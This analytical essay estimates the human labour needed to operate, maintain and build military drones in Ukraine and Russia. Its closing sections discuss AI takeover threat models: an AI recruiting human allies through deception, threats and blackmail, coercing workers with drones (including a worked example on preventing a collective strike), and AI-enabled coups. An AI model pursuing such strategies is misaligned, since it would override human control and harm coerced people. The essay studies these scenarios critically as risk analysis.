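Ukraine has a separate military branch for drones, the Unmanned Systems Forces. According to a Radio Svoboda headline, the branch makes up 2.5 percent of military personnel and accounts for 35 percent of hits on enemy targets. If those figures are right, it averages 14 times as many hits per person as the military as a whole.

Most of Ukraine's drone crews serve outside the Unmanned Systems Forces. Kyiv Post counts drone units in more than 100 brigades and close to 500 battalions and regiments. In October 2026 the Ground Forces presented their own "Drone Forces", organised at every level from battalion to corps, according to the Ukrainian news site Focus. According to official statements, about 80,000 people are involved in drone operations, of whom only some 15,000 belong to the Unmanned Systems Forces. If those 15,000 are 2.5 percent of the military,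 the 80,000 are about 13 percent.

A fairer comparison is between the Unmanned Systems Forces and other drone personnel. If those 65,000 people made all the remaining hits, the specialist branch made about 2.3 times as many hits per person. If drones made only 90 percent of all hits, the ratio rises to about 2.8. The elite branch's advantage is large in both cases, but far smaller than 14 to one.

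Most people in even the specialist branch do not fly. It advertises roughly two non-flying jobs for each pilot's job. If the same ratio held across all 80,000 people, about 27,000 would be pilots, near the bottom of the commanders' estimated range. In March 2026 Ukrainian drone units flew more than 11,000 missions a day, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia building a 165,000-strong drone army. We cannot afford to stop* (2026). That is about one mission a day for every seven people.

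The figure of 80,000 probably still leaves out much of the work. Infantry hold the positions in front of the drone crews, and other soldiers jam or shoot down the Russian drones that target the crews. If Russian infantry reached the cellars where the crews work, the crews could not launch their drones. Matlack, Schwartz and Gill (2025), who interviewed people across Ukraine's drone effort for the London School of Economics, also count volunteers, charities and drone schools as part of the "crew".

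Russia is also expanding its drone units. Ukrainian intelligence put them at 80,000 soldiers at the start of 2026, with a plan for 165,000 by the end of the year and 200,000 by 2030, according to Forces News' *Drone kills*. Syrskyi said the number had reached 101,000 by April, according to Balachuk (2026), *Russia plans to increase its unmanned systems forces to 165,000 personnel*. To meet the 2026 target, Russia would then have needed to add more than 7,000 soldiers a month, about as many as it had been adding. Matlack and Gill mention a far larger Russian ambition, to train 1.5 million drone operators by 2030. These figures come mostly from Ukraine, which has reason to stress the threat. But neither army would have much reason to recruit on this scale if drones were close to operating without people.

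### Why a Reaper needs more people than an FPV drone

The MQ-9 Reaper is a large American drone that carries missiles and cameras. A Reaper combat air patrol keeps an aircraft over an area around the clock, which takes several shifts and usually several aircraft. *Apples and Oranges*, an older piece in Air & Space Forces Magazine, puts the staff for one patrol at about 170 people. A guest commentary for RUSI gives a similar figure of up to 150 to 200 people for older large drones.

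Part of the work is needed because the crew flying the mission is far from the aircraft. U.S. Department of Defense (2019) describes "remote split operations", in which one crew near the runway handles take-off and landing over a direct radio link, and another flies the mission by satellite. The Reaper also has to return in good condition, so it needs an airfield, people to recover it and mechanics to prepare it for the next flight.

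Some of the people counted do not handle machines. The same magazine reports that a patrol by the Global Hawk, an unarmed surveillance drone, involves about 260 people, of whom some 160 analyse images. The other 100 are fewer than the 170 on a Reaper patrol, but an Air Force spokesman warned against comparing the two directly because the aircraft do different jobs. The same caution applies to comparisons with FPV drones. An FPV strike involves five to seven people, so the 170 on a Reaper patrol could form 24 to 34 such groups, but those groups could not watch a place hundreds of kilometres away all day.

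FPV crews don't get their drones back, so nobody has to land them, check them for cracks after the flight or replace worn bearings. The US Air Force wants some of this advantage too. In 2026, Breaking Defense reported that the Air Force had set requirements for a Reaper replacement that would be cheaper, easy to mass-produce and less damaging to lose.

Using a drone only once moves some of the labour from the unit to the factory. Suppose any drone takes half an hour to prepare for a flight, and a reusable bomber also needs five hours of repair after every ten flights. The unit then spends an hour of labour on each bomber flight and half an hour on each flight of a single-use FPV drone. But ten FPV flights also use up ten drones that other people had to build.

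Reusable drones need people to maintain them. Heavy bombers cost about $20,000 and can fly several trips a night, so a unit has good reason to repair them. Before each trip, somebody has to load the cargo or bombs and make sure the batteries have enough charge. Cold drains the batteries quickly, and ice can ruin the shape of a propeller. A sea drone packed with explosives is destroyed when it hits a ship, but the small boat in TechRadar's *Ukraine unveils tiny 'aircraft carrier' but for FPV drone* carries FPV drones towards their targets and can be reused. If it returns, people have to load new drones, refuel or recharge it and deal with the effects of salt water.

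### Robots that carry supplies

Ukraine's ground robots completed a record 31,398 missions in October 2026, more than four times the 7,511 in January. Farrell (2026) writes in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* that the vast majority were simple supply runs. Almost every Ukrainian brigade had a ground-robot company or battalion. The General Staff counted almost 2,000 missions in November 2025, according to UNN, but may have counted them differently.

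The October total comes to about 1,000 missions a day. It covers successful missions that units logged to earn points for equipment, so it leaves out missions in which the robot got stuck or Russian drones destroyed it on the way. Supply limits the number of missions as well as demand. In June, Syrskyi said supply problems were holding back the use of ground robots, ArmyInform reports.

A supply robot replaces the driver and the people who would otherwise carry the supplies on foot. Soldiers at the depot still have to charge it, lift the boxes onto it and tie them down. At the other end, infantry have to leave their shelter to unload it while Russian drones may be watching. If it carries a wounded man back, they have to get him onto it and medics have to lift him off. If it loses a track halfway, soldiers either go out to repair it or abandon it.

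The saving can still be large. Suppose a position needs 150 kilograms of supplies from 14 kilometres away. Six soldiers could carry 25 kilograms each, walking four hours in each direction, for a total of 48 hours of labour. A robot moving at the same pace needs one operator for eight hours, plus perhaps two hours for loading, unloading and charging, and most of those ten hours are spent in a shelter. Even if only half the robots got through, each delivery would take about 20 hours of labour, plus the cost of the lost robots. Most of the soldiers' work in this example is walking, so a robot without hands can replace most of it.

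Heavy drones also save soldiers from walking. Molloy describes special night teams that load 15-kilogram sacks of food, water and ammunition onto bomber drones and fly the sacks to platoons that trucks can't reach. In 2025 a surrounded unit near Avdiivka lived on such deliveries for days until relief arrived. The drones drop their loads, with or without a parachute, which is easier than unloading a ground robot. On another occasion a drone delivered an electric bike for evacuating a wounded soldier, which helped only because somebody there could ride it.

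### Launch boxes and docking stations

Some companies have tried to automate the dangerous launch instead. The ground robot Ratel H can carry up to four fibre-optic FPV drones to a launch point while the crew stays further back, according to DroneXL (2026). Khomenko and Frolova report that the manufacturer says no operator has to be at the launch point. *Ukraine unveils robotic platform for launching multiple FPV drones simultaneously* (Khrystoforov, 2025) describes a similar machine, the Karakurt, which holds six drones on two rails.

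People have to load the drones onto these machines and arm them. They can do this in a garage instead of a field under observation, but they have to load just as many drones. At the rate of 450,000 FPV launches a month that Ukraine reported in June, crews would have to fill a six-drone launcher about 2,500 times a day. At roughly 13 drones per Russian casualty, a launcher would need more than two full loads to cause one casualty.

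Pilots can work much further from the launch site than the people who load the drones. Euromaidan Press (2026) reports that Ukraine has approved a control system, Hornet Vision Ctrl, whose maker says pilots can use it from anywhere in the world. Molloy dates the first confirmed interceptions by remotely operated drones to the night of 24 March 2026. The pilot may be in Kyiv, Lviv or abroad, but the interceptor still takes off near the Shahed's path, where people have to deliver and prepare it. The work is divided in a similar way for the Reaper, which is a much more expensive aircraft.

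Docking stations automate some of the work between flights. Defence Blog's *A.Drones unveil Watchbird fully autonomous drone system* describes a weatherproof box where a surveillance drone lands, recharges and goes through automatic checks before its next flight. Charging is easy to automate here because the drone returns to the same place each time, and the makers can design the drone and the box to fit each other. A drone that carries only a camera also doesn't need to be reloaded.

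Engineers could probably build a similar box that loads a bomber drone with standard munitions. It would need a magazine rather than a dexterous hand, just as a machine gun can be fed from a belt. A person would still have to refill the magazine and replace broken propellers. Such boxes could greatly reduce how often people visit a launch site, but they work best when nothing unexpected breaks.

### The preparation behind Spiderweb

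On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russian bombers with FPV drones launched from trucks deep inside Russia. The roofs of wooden cabins on the trucks opened by remote control, and pilots in Kyiv flew the drones to their targets. According to the SBU's *June 1, 2025*, the attack used 117 drones at four airfields and took more than a year and a half to prepare.

People did a great deal of work by hand to prepare the Spiderweb attack, even though nobody seemed to be there when it happened. Nasha Niva's *Ukrainian operation "Spiderweb" could have failed at the last minute*, which retells a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes two of them. Artem and Kateryna Timofeev, a former DJ and a tattoo artist, were Ukrainians living in Chelyabinsk. The SBU, Ukraine's security service, gave them lie-detector tests in Lviv and taught them to assemble the drones and cabins.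 Artem then set up a haulage company and interviewed about 20 drivers. The Kyiv Independent's *We went to hell and back to achieve this result* reports that the rented office and warehouse were one block from the local headquarters of Russia's security service.

The couple assembled 150 drones and eight cabins from smuggled parts in a week, with SBU officers guiding them by video. That is about 11 drones per person per day. Neither had an engineering career, but both learned what the SBU's chief called "very narrowly specialized technical work" in an interview reported by RBC-Ukraine. They had more trouble with the cabins than with the drones, because one roof kept slipping off its hinges.

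The drivers did not know they were carrying drones. The SBU had planned the attack for early May but postponed it after several drivers got drunk over the holidays. Later, 290 kilometres from Chelyabinsk, the roof came off a cabin on the road and its driver found the drones inside. Timofeev told him that the cabin was for hunters, who used the drones to track animals. The driver believed him and, with help from a local tractor driver, made the repair the operation depended on by putting the roof back.

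The SBU says the attack damaged 41 aircraft, at least ten of them beyond repair, while The Kyiv Independent reports 13 to 21 heavy bombers destroyed. Some Western analysts think the SBU's figure is too high.

A fifth truck never reached its airfield. It was a late replacement for one that had broken down, and the connection to its cabin was unreliable. SBU officers tried to talk the driver through fixing the wiring, but he stopped answering. Janes reports that the munitions exploded on the way to the Ukrainka airbase. The driver died, probably after a short circuit started a fire. The other four trucks carried an average of 29 drones each, so the fault probably deprived the SBU of about a fifth of the drones meant for the attack.

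## The labour and parts that go into building a drone

The couple who assembled the Spiderweb drones had never worked as engineers, and many of Ukraine's volunteer drone builders were just as new to the work. A former florist founded Klyn Drones, a workshop in the basement of a Kyiv apartment block. *Ukraine’s DIY drone makers are helping fighters on the front lines* (Beardsley, 2025) describes a former barista supervising the work there and a trainee who was soldering motors after a couple of weeks.

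### From frame to finished drone

Workers first line up the frame's carbon-fibre arms and screw them together. They then mount the motors, insulate and solder the wires, and fit the camera and radio. Finally, they inspect and test the drone. The tools are mostly screwdrivers, pliers, tweezers and a soldering iron.

Some of these jobs need more dexterity than others. Driving a screw is relatively easy because the part is rigid and the hole is always in the same place. Seigneur's *From Florist to Drone Maker* describes a 79-year-old volunteer at Klyn whose fingers shook but who could assemble a frame by pausing and starting again. Wires are harder because the worker has to hold each one still while soldering it.

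Klyn also changes the video transmitters and control systems in each batch to suit the jamming on a particular part of the front. It test-flies one drone in ten and rebuilds any that fail.

### One drone every three minutes

Volynskyi (2026), in *A drone made every three minutes*, reports that one worker at Vyrii Industries, a much larger Ukrainian manufacturer, used to assemble four to six drones a day. By May 2026 the company had split the job between nine people, each doing a single step, such as putting the frame together, attaching the motors or securing the wires. The line finishes a drone every three minutes. An inspector checks every drone at the end and sends faulty ones back to the assembler, so that the line doesn't repeat a mistake across a whole batch.

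At Vyrii, nine people each spend three minutes on a drone, for a total of 27 minutes of labour. The old method took 80 to 120 minutes, assuming an eight-hour day. Vyrii cut the labour by 66% to 78%, apparently just by dividing the work differently, without robots.

Ukraine planned to make 7 million military drones in 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*. It made 800,000 in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine says over 160 companies have the capacity to build more than 8 million FPV drones in 2026. At the launch rate Ukraine reported for June, it would use about 5.4 million FPV drones a year, so the 7 million target is at least believable.

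If each of the 7 million drones took 27 minutes, final assembly would take

7,000,000 × 27 ÷ 60 = 3,150,000 hours

If each worked 1,800 hours a year, 1,750 full-time workers could do it on fewer than 200 lines like Vyrii's. The old method would have needed about 5,200 to 7,800 workers.

Far more people operate drones than would be needed to assemble them this way. Official statements suggest that 80,000 people take part in Ukraine's drone operations, which would be about 46 for each assembler in this calculation. Steckler reports that Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. The defence ministry's figure was a tenth of that, about 5,000, which would still be almost three times the number of assemblers.

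Using an FPV drone also takes more labour than assembling it. A 15-minute sortie that occupies five to seven people takes 75 to 105 minutes of labour, roughly three to four times as much as assembly.

### What the 27 minutes leave out

The real number of assemblers must be higher than 1,750. Vyrii presented its line at an industry conference where it was also recruiting, so the three-minute figure probably describes a line that is running well. If missing parts, breaks and repairs stopped the lines 30 percent of the time, Ukraine would need 2,500 people. It is also unclear whether the nine include the inspector.

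The calculation treats all 7 million drones as small. In March, Ukraine was launching about 7,000 long-range drones a month, a rate of 84,000 a year. If each took 40 hours to assemble, they would take 3.36 million hours, more than the calculated total for all 7 million drones.

In *The Hidden Costs of FPV Production* (Koval, 2026), Valerii Zarubin, co-founder of the drone maker BlueBird Tech, says that even a single assembler needs a manager, quality control, research staff and a warehouse. BlueBird spreads production over dozens of sites with 30 to 50 people each because a large factory would be too easy to attack. This raises costs, probably in part because the sites have to duplicate some jobs.

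Soldiers do some of the assembly too. ArmyInform's *Every drone has its own personality* (2026) describes a marine brigade's workshop that inspects, repairs and modifies FPV drones before the pilots get them. The 109th Separate Mountain Assault Battalion has advertised for its own assembler in *FPV Drone Assembler*. The sum also leaves out the munitions.

The largest omission is the labour that goes into the parts. Steckler interviewed a Ukrainian electronics manufacturer that pays its average worker $500 a month. At that wage, 27 minutes of final assembly would cost about $1.50, less than half a percent of the roughly $360 price of BlueBird's 10-inch FPV drone.

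The rest of the price covers materials, machines, interest and profit as well as wages, so it is not a direct measure of the hours worked. If a third of the $360 ends up as wages somewhere along the supply chain, at an average of $5 an hour, it would pay for 24 hours of work per drone, over 50 times as much as on the Vyrii line. Seven million drones would then take about 93,000 full-time workers, more than the 80,000 people who operate them. These assumptions are guesses, but they suggest that the hidden labour in the supply chain could easily exceed the visible labour.

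### Motors, batteries, chips and fibre

Much of that hidden labour takes place in China. The table shows how much of each part Ukrainian firms supplied around the end of 2025. It uses research by the Snake Island Institute in Kyiv, as reported by Euromaidan Press and Militarnyi. The last column draws on the Snake Island Institute's *Building the Arsenal* and ABC News' *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine's drone arsenal* (2026).

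| Part | Ukrainian share | What Ukraine still had to import |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | 85% | Carbon fibre |
| Radio control system | 70% | Chips and other small electronic parts |
| Flight controller | 25% | Chips and other small electronic parts |
| Motor | 14% | Magnets and copper |
| Thermal camera | 14% | Infrared sensors and lenses |
| Battery | Not given | Cells |
| Fibre-optic cable | Not given | Optical fibre |

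Ukraine is better at assembling drone parts than at making their components. Kyiv Independent's *'Little by little away from China'* reports that Ukrainian companies have begun to mass-produce motors but still need imported magnets. Seven million quadcopters, with four motors each, would need 28 million motors. Ukraine can also make some circuit boards, but Snake Island Institute found that it made none of the tiny electronic components soldered onto them.

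This makes it hard to say how much of a drone is Ukrainian. Vyrii announced in 2025 that it had built drones entirely from Ukrainian parts. In October 2026 its founder told the Associated Press that 70 to 80 percent of its components came from Ukraine. The first claim may have been about one model and the second about the whole range, but it is unclear from either where the magnets and chips inside the parts came from.

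Customs records have a similar problem, because many parts recorded as Polish or Czech were probably Chinese. ABC News reports that the share of Ukraine's imported drone parts coming directly from China fell from nearly 90 percent at the beginning of 2024 to 28 percent in the first eight months of 2026. Zarubin says Chinese restrictions keep manufacturers from selling directly to Ukraine, so BlueBird buys through companies in the United States or Europe, which add costs and delays.

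Buying parts can take far longer than assembling them. Chinese factories may need one to three months to make an order, and bulky goods such as batteries then spend about three months at sea. Production also stops for the Chinese New Year. Zarubin says Ukrainian manufacturers finance this wait partly with private loans at 2 to 7 percent a month. If a company borrowed the full $500 cost of a drone for six months at those rates, it would owe $60 to $210 in simple interest, at least 40 times the $1.50 in wages for assembling the drone.

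China could therefore slow Ukraine's drone production without using force, much as the Starshield speed limit slowed its drones. An executive at Odd Systems, which develops drone cameras, told the Associated Press that if China cut off supplies, "we are blinded". An executive at TAF Industries, another Ukrainian manufacturer, estimated that switching entirely to Western parts could raise costs by up to 60 percent and cut production by a similar amount. A 60 percent cut would reduce planned production for 2026 to 2.8 million drones, still more than Ukraine built in 2024. A sudden embargo would probably hurt more than a planned switch, because new suppliers take time to expand.

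Some suppliers outside China are growing. The Croatian company Orqa says its factory can make 280,000 drones a year with its own components, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Orqa Scales Production Capacity to 280,000 Drones* (2025). That is only 4 percent of Ukraine's target. Europe has also had to accept some dependence on Chinese drone components, and CNA's *Europe's race to arm Ukraine* (2026) reports that Kyiv obtained a European Union exemption to buy them.

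Russia depends on foreign parts too. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s New Geran-5 Drone Is Basically a Cruise Missile* reports that Ukrainian intelligence counted 93 foreign-made electronic components in one new type of Geran. But Russia has easier access to Chinese parts than Ukraine does. Tollast (2025), in *Drones*, found that China was tightening export controls, particularly on Ukraine, while more components flowed to Russia.

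### Basements, Russian drone halls and a company of fifteen

OSW traces volunteer workshops like Klyn to the early phase of the full-scale war, when the army underfunded its drone units and volunteers raised money to equip them. In April 2025 Klyn was making about 100 drones a month, and its supervisor knew of at least 15 similar workshops in Kyiv. Fifteen workshops of that size would make 18,000 drones a year, about half as many as a single Vyrii line makes in 1,800 hours.

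The workshops make up for some of this by being flexible. Klyn's founder watches videos that soldiers send from the front and changes the next batch accordingly. Three full-time engineers and about ten regular volunteers worked there by late 2025. If output was still around 100 drones a month, the engineers' time alone came to about 4.5 hours per drone, although some of it went to training volunteers and developing a larger drone.

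Russia builds most of its Gerans in one place, the Alabuga special economic zone in Tatarstan. *Russia built five more halls for the drones it assembles* (Zoria, 2026) reports that the plant had gained five more production halls by September 2026. The new halls are evidence of planned capacity, but they do not show how many drones the plant was finishing. Ukrinform's *ISW says Russia cannot maintain Shahed drone production pace without Chinese components* reports that Russia has also opened a production line in Izhevsk, and that Alabuga hires women, children and foreigners. Steckler notes that it has coerced some of these workers.

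Many companies also help make small Russian drones. Ukrainian intelligence named 20 Russian firms that help produce the Molniya, a cheap attack drone that also uses Chinese electronics, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s Molniya Drone Family Expands*.

Building the American LUCAS seems to take very few people. LUCAS is a one-way attack drone that the small company SpektreWorks reverse-engineered from the Shahed. Steckler reports that SpektreWorks may have as few as fifteen employees and no venture capital. The company won a $30 million contract in summer 2025, and LUCAS was flying in combat less than a year later.

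This is good evidence that a small team can design a useful weapon quickly, but weaker evidence that fifteen people can make it in large numbers. At $35,000 each, the price of a basic Shahed, the whole contract would have paid for fewer than 900 drones. Russia launched more than that at Ukraine in two days in May 2026. Steckler considers SpektreWorks' capacity unclear, and an employee count would leave out workers at its suppliers.

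Drones cost much more to build in the United States than in Ukraine, but wages explain hardly any of the difference. Steckler puts comparable American wages at about ten times the Ukrainian level, which would raise the cost of 27 minutes' assembly from $1.50 to about $15. BlueBird's drone costs $360, while Zarubin gives a figure of roughly $5,000 for American 10-inch drones. Zarubin attributes the gap to parts from outside China, larger profit margins and slower development. One manufacturer told Steckler that avoiding Chinese components made drones "literally 100 times more expensive" to build in the United States, though Zarubin's comparison suggests about 14 times.

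### Which jobs machines already do

Machines are most useful before final assembly. *U.S. Army Invests in New Assembly Technology to Boost Drone Production* (Weber, July 2026) describes a new motor line at an army depot in Pennsylvania that can make 500,000 motors a year, enough for 125,000 quadcopters. The Army eventually hopes to build a million small drones a year through a programme called SkyFoundry. If they were all quadcopters, they would need eight times as many motors as the line can make.

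The depot was also installing a circuit-board line and robots that assemble wire harnesses, the bundles of cable that connect a machine's electrical parts. Robots would save more skilled handwork in wiring than in any other part of assembly. But the first robot for SkyFoundry was not due until August, and the Army said the robots would complement its workers.

Robots can also do some of the structural work. DroneXL (2025) reports that Chinese researchers used a robot arm to drill holes in the fuselage of a military drone twice as fast as skilled workers, with no rejects. Lasers scanned the curved surface, while other sensors measured how far it bent and adjusted the pressure. *Startup Develops Factory To Print And Glue Together Thousands Of Drones* (Reim) reports that the American company Divergent has 23 robot arms that join 3D-printed structures faster than the company can print the parts.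 Both systems handle large, rigid pieces but not wiring.

Whole drones are harder to automate. In December 2025, *Quantum Systems and Frontline Robotics set up Europe’s first foreign drone production* (Tech.eu, 2025) reported a "fully automated" line in Germany to build Ukrainian drones. Within a day or so, a company spokesperson said workers would initially assemble the drones by hand and automation would come gradually (Rozouvan, 2025, *Quantum Systems and Frontline JV to produce 10,000 Zoom and Linza UAVs*).

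Reporters who visited in spring 2026 found some workers assembling parts at metal tables while others tested cameras and guidance systems on laptops. RFE/RL's *Everyone Wants Ukraine’s Drones* (2026) reported about 60 employees, most of whom worked 10 to 12 hours a day, six days a week. The venture was still recruiting in May. Quantum Systems' *Drone Assembly Technician (m/f/d)* (2026) calls for "fine motor skills" and lists screwdrivers, magnifiers and possibly a soldering iron among the tools.

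The venture planned to employ 200 people by the end of 2026 and had an order for at least 10,000 drones that year. At 1,800 hours per employee, a staff of 200 making 10,000 drones a year would put 36 hours into each, 80 times the figure for the Vyrii line. The comparison is unfair because the venture was new, its staff includes managers and engineers, and it makes reusable drones that are more complicated than a basic FPV. But it shows how much labour a company may need beyond its assembly line.

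Other evidence suggests that automation can go further when a company makes one design in very large numbers. DroneXL recalls a video of a factory run by DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the civilian drone market. In the video, drones from around 2018 moved between stations and went through tests largely automatically. The German machine builder GROB (2026) advertises complete assembly lines for drones, but its brochure does not show that any customer is running one.

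Robots may already be fast enough for some of the remaining work. The system that needed 27 seconds to insert a rigid connector could insert six in the three minutes between drones on the Vyrii line. It would still have to handle loose cables and solder joints, and adapt to a design that might change next month.

Money is probably a bigger obstacle in Ukraine. Górski, Prykhodzhenko and colleagues (2025), in *Technical and Economic Analysis of a Robotic Station*, simulated a robot station that assembles the body of an FPV drone. In the simulation, the station cut production time by 30 to 50 percent and paid for itself in about 3.3 years, which is a long time in a war where manufacturers may have to change a drone within days.

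If robots cut the labour on a whole line like Vyrii's by the same percentage, they would save 45 to 75 cents per drone at Ukrainian wages. A line making 36,000 drones a year would save about $16,000 to $27,000, too little to pay for many robots. At American wages it would save ten times as much. Ukraine therefore relies on people for final assembly because labour is cheap and designs change often, as well as because robot hands are clumsy.

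## Whether force can command the human hands it lacks

If robots are too clumsy or too expensive to build and maintain drones, people can keep doing the work. This suggests a short argument that military power does not depend on dexterous machines at all:

1. Drones can threaten people without any dexterity.
2. People will supply dexterity under threat or for pay.
3. So whoever controls the drones does not need dexterous machines.

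The war gives the first premise some support. Russian soldiers have disarmed themselves in front of a robot, and families have fled Kherson. The second premise is plainly true of pay, since paid workers and volunteers assemble drones in Ukraine every day, but it is doubtful for work under threat. A family that flees complies once, in plain view, whereas a worker has to comply for months, and an observer may not be able to tell a good solder joint from a bad one until the drone fails.

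### The drones need the workers first

The argument is also circular. A drone cannot threaten anyone until people have built, charged and armed it. If those people are the ones it is supposed to threaten, they could all stop work, and the drone would be useless once its battery ran down.

Human rulers have the same problem, and many have stayed in power despite it. David Hume wrote in 1741 that force is always on the side of the governed, because they far outnumber those who govern. He added that a tyrant might drive his subjects like animals but still had to win over his own guards. Armed drones could replace many of the guards, but the ruler would then have to win over the mechanics who maintain the drones.

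A controller who needs more workers could start with a stock of working drones and a small group of willing workers, then use both to control more people. The controller could also prevent the workers from acting together. Suppose 1,000 workers face 20 armed drones. A worker who strikes alone will almost certainly be a target, but if everyone strikes, each faces a 2 percent chance of being hit. They may all keep working anyway, because nobody wants to be the first to stop. The controller would also lose 20 drones and up to 20 workers by carrying out the threat.

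Guarding workers must also take less labour than the workers provide. Ukraine's drone units fly about one mission a day for every seven people. Keeping one small drone over a factory all day would take 48 half-hour flights, or about 336 people at that rate. A factory with 1,000 workers could spare that many people, unlike a workshop with 100. Flights over a quiet factory would need fewer people than flights at the front, and docking stations would reduce that number further. A fence and some fixed cameras would take even less labour, so a sensible controller would keep the drones mostly in reserve.

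### How writers on AI risk treat human labour

Writers who worry about AI seizing power have considered how it might get physical work done, though usually briefly. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) lists ways an AI system with the wrong objectives might gain power over people, including by taking control of automated infrastructure such as factories, weapons and electrical grids. Carlsmith thinks this would be much easier than controlling infrastructure that needs human labour, and that much more of the world's infrastructure may be automated by the time such systems exist.

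Carlsmith suggests that the system could get people to do the remaining work through payment, promises, persuasion or coercion, whether by physical threat or blackmail. Carlsmith lists destructive capacity separately and notes that threats of destruction could help the system achieve its other ends, which comes close to the argument above. But Carlsmith does not estimate how many workers the system would need or explain who would arm it before it could threaten them. Carlsmith gives the list partly to show that even a very capable system would face real constraints, and adds that the system might gain power mainly by peaceful means, such as selling useful services.

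Holden Karnofsky goes further in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). Karnofsky imagines AI that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, and no more, and argues that it would be dangerous through sheer numbers. If training the first such system takes 10³⁰ calculations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second, the computing power that trained it could instead run copies for a total of

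10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

This is about 300 million years, enough to run some 300 million copies for a year. None of them would have hands.

Karnofsky expects the copies to recruit human allies through deception, threats and sincere promises of good treatment later. The allies would rent servers and buy property in their own names, giving the AIs a "headquarters" that the authorities might not recognise as a danger. There the AIs could make money, build factories and produce robots and weapons, until governments hesitated to attack. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the companies trying to build powerful AI, similarly writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that such AI would have no body but could direct people, order materials and control existing robots.

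Karnofsky's account mostly avoids the circularity, because money and persuasion come before armed force. The early threats could be blackmail, which needs no weapons. But he says little about who would build and run the factories, where most of the manual work would be. The allies would have to hire builders, electricians and assembly workers, who might not know whom they were working for, just as the lorry drivers in the Spiderweb attack did not know they were carrying drones. A warehouse with 150 drones can escape notice for a while, but a factory that supplies an army would be much harder to hide.

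### Coups with fewer soldiers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, examines how a small group could use AI to seize control of a country, with people rather than AI giving the orders. Plotters have always needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. In Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

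Machines that obeyed only the head of state, or secretly obeyed someone else, would remove this check. Davidson and colleagues point out that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces did not intervene. Plotters might therefore need only a small part of a country's military machines.

A coup also needs far less new labour than Karnofsky's headquarters, because the plotters take over a country whose power stations and factories already have staff. Most of those workers will probably turn up the next morning because they need their wages. The people who charge and arm the drones could still refuse to help. But a technician in a depot may not learn what the drones are for until after they have taken off, whereas a soldier ordered to storm a parliament knows what he is being asked to do. Refusals by technicians would matter more if the fighting lasted weeks.

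### Cotra and Lee on how many people AI needs

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debated when AI might manage without any human labour. Cotra works at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Lee is a journalist who writes about AI and robotics. Cotra calls such AI self-sufficient, meaning it would have enough mines, factories, power plants and robots to maintain itself and keep growing even if every human died.

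Cotra thought self-sufficient AI would more likely than not arrive within ten years. Lee gave it less than a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years and a 10 or 20 percent chance that it would never arrive.

Cotra and Lee disagreed largely about robot bodies. Cotra suspected that poor software was the main reason humanoid robots were not very useful, so better AI could quickly put existing robots to work. Lee thought their hands were also inadequate and that they broke down too easily. A robot that needs a new elbow motor every week is not worth buying, while a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. Lee expected that producing hundreds of millions of affordable, repairable robots would take another 10 to 20 years after someone built a good prototype.

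Lee's caution came partly from experience. Six years earlier, he had written that sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to spread everywhere. The robots worked, and the company that made them had grown, but the robots were still not everywhere. He also conceded that cheap, reliable robots could do most jobs with poor hands, perhaps if people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs.

Cotra then suggested a weaker milestone. Perhaps a thousand people could sustain a population of AIs by doing unskilled physical work, wearing head cameras and following an AI's instructions through earpieces. Lee agreed that something like this could be possible a decade or more before robots replaced people, though he hoped people would not put up with it.

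The Spiderweb operation gives a little evidence about directing people remotely. It worked for the couple who assembled the drones, who had agreed to take part, but not for the driver with the faulty wiring, who had not agreed.

Lee thought a thousand people would be far too few. Cotra imagined millions of robots with only thousands of people to help them. Lee first put the number of people needed at tens of millions, then said he did not know whether it was in the millions or the hundreds of millions. He argued that a robot might do 99 percent of the work at a mine in Chile, but somebody would have to be there to do the rest.

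The number of workers the AI needs depends heavily on how many sites must have someone present. For a rough estimate, suppose its supply chain has 100,000 sites, and each needs one person on hand at all times. A week has 168 hours, so at 40 hours per worker each site needs 4.2 people, or 420,000 in total, even if each person does only a few minutes of handwork a day. Cotra's lower number would require a much more compact supply chain, or robots that can deal with almost every breakdown.

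Cotra guessed that AI currently depends on tens of millions of people, and wanted someone to map the supply chain and track the number as it shrinks. She thought this mattered because if AI needed only hundreds or thousands of people, it might take over with the help of "a small number of coerced people or willing defectors".

### Young women at the Alabuga drone factory

No AI has yet commanded a factory workforce, but governments have built advanced weapons with people who had been deceived or could not leave. Russia does this at Alabuga, where it builds most of its Geran drones.

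In December 2022, managers had filled only 16 of the factory's 479 posts, according to leaked documents analysed in *Youth Exploited for Military Drone Production at the Alabuga Special Economic Zone* (Faragasso and Albright, 2024). To find more workers, they turned to teenagers from Alabuga Polytechnic, a local technical college, and to young foreign women recruited through the Alabuga Start programme. In the plans for 2023, these two groups made up more than 70 percent of a day shift of over 1,100 people.

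In Associated Press' *Africans recruited to work in Russia say they were duped* (2024), the women describe advertisements that offered a free plane ticket, money and an adventure in Europe. Some expected to study and work in hospitality, and learned only on arrival that they would be assembling attack drones. One woman, who built airframes, called it "a trap".

The pay was also lower than many expected. Alabuga Start advertised 60,000 roubles a month in 2024, but Aberystwyth University's *Russia is turning to African women and conscripted North Koreans* (2025) puts earnings at around 40,000. The airframe worker said managers deducted airfare, housing, medical care and Russian lessons from her pay, leaving her struggling to pay bus fares. Another worker sent home up to $150 a month, and one said she loved the job.

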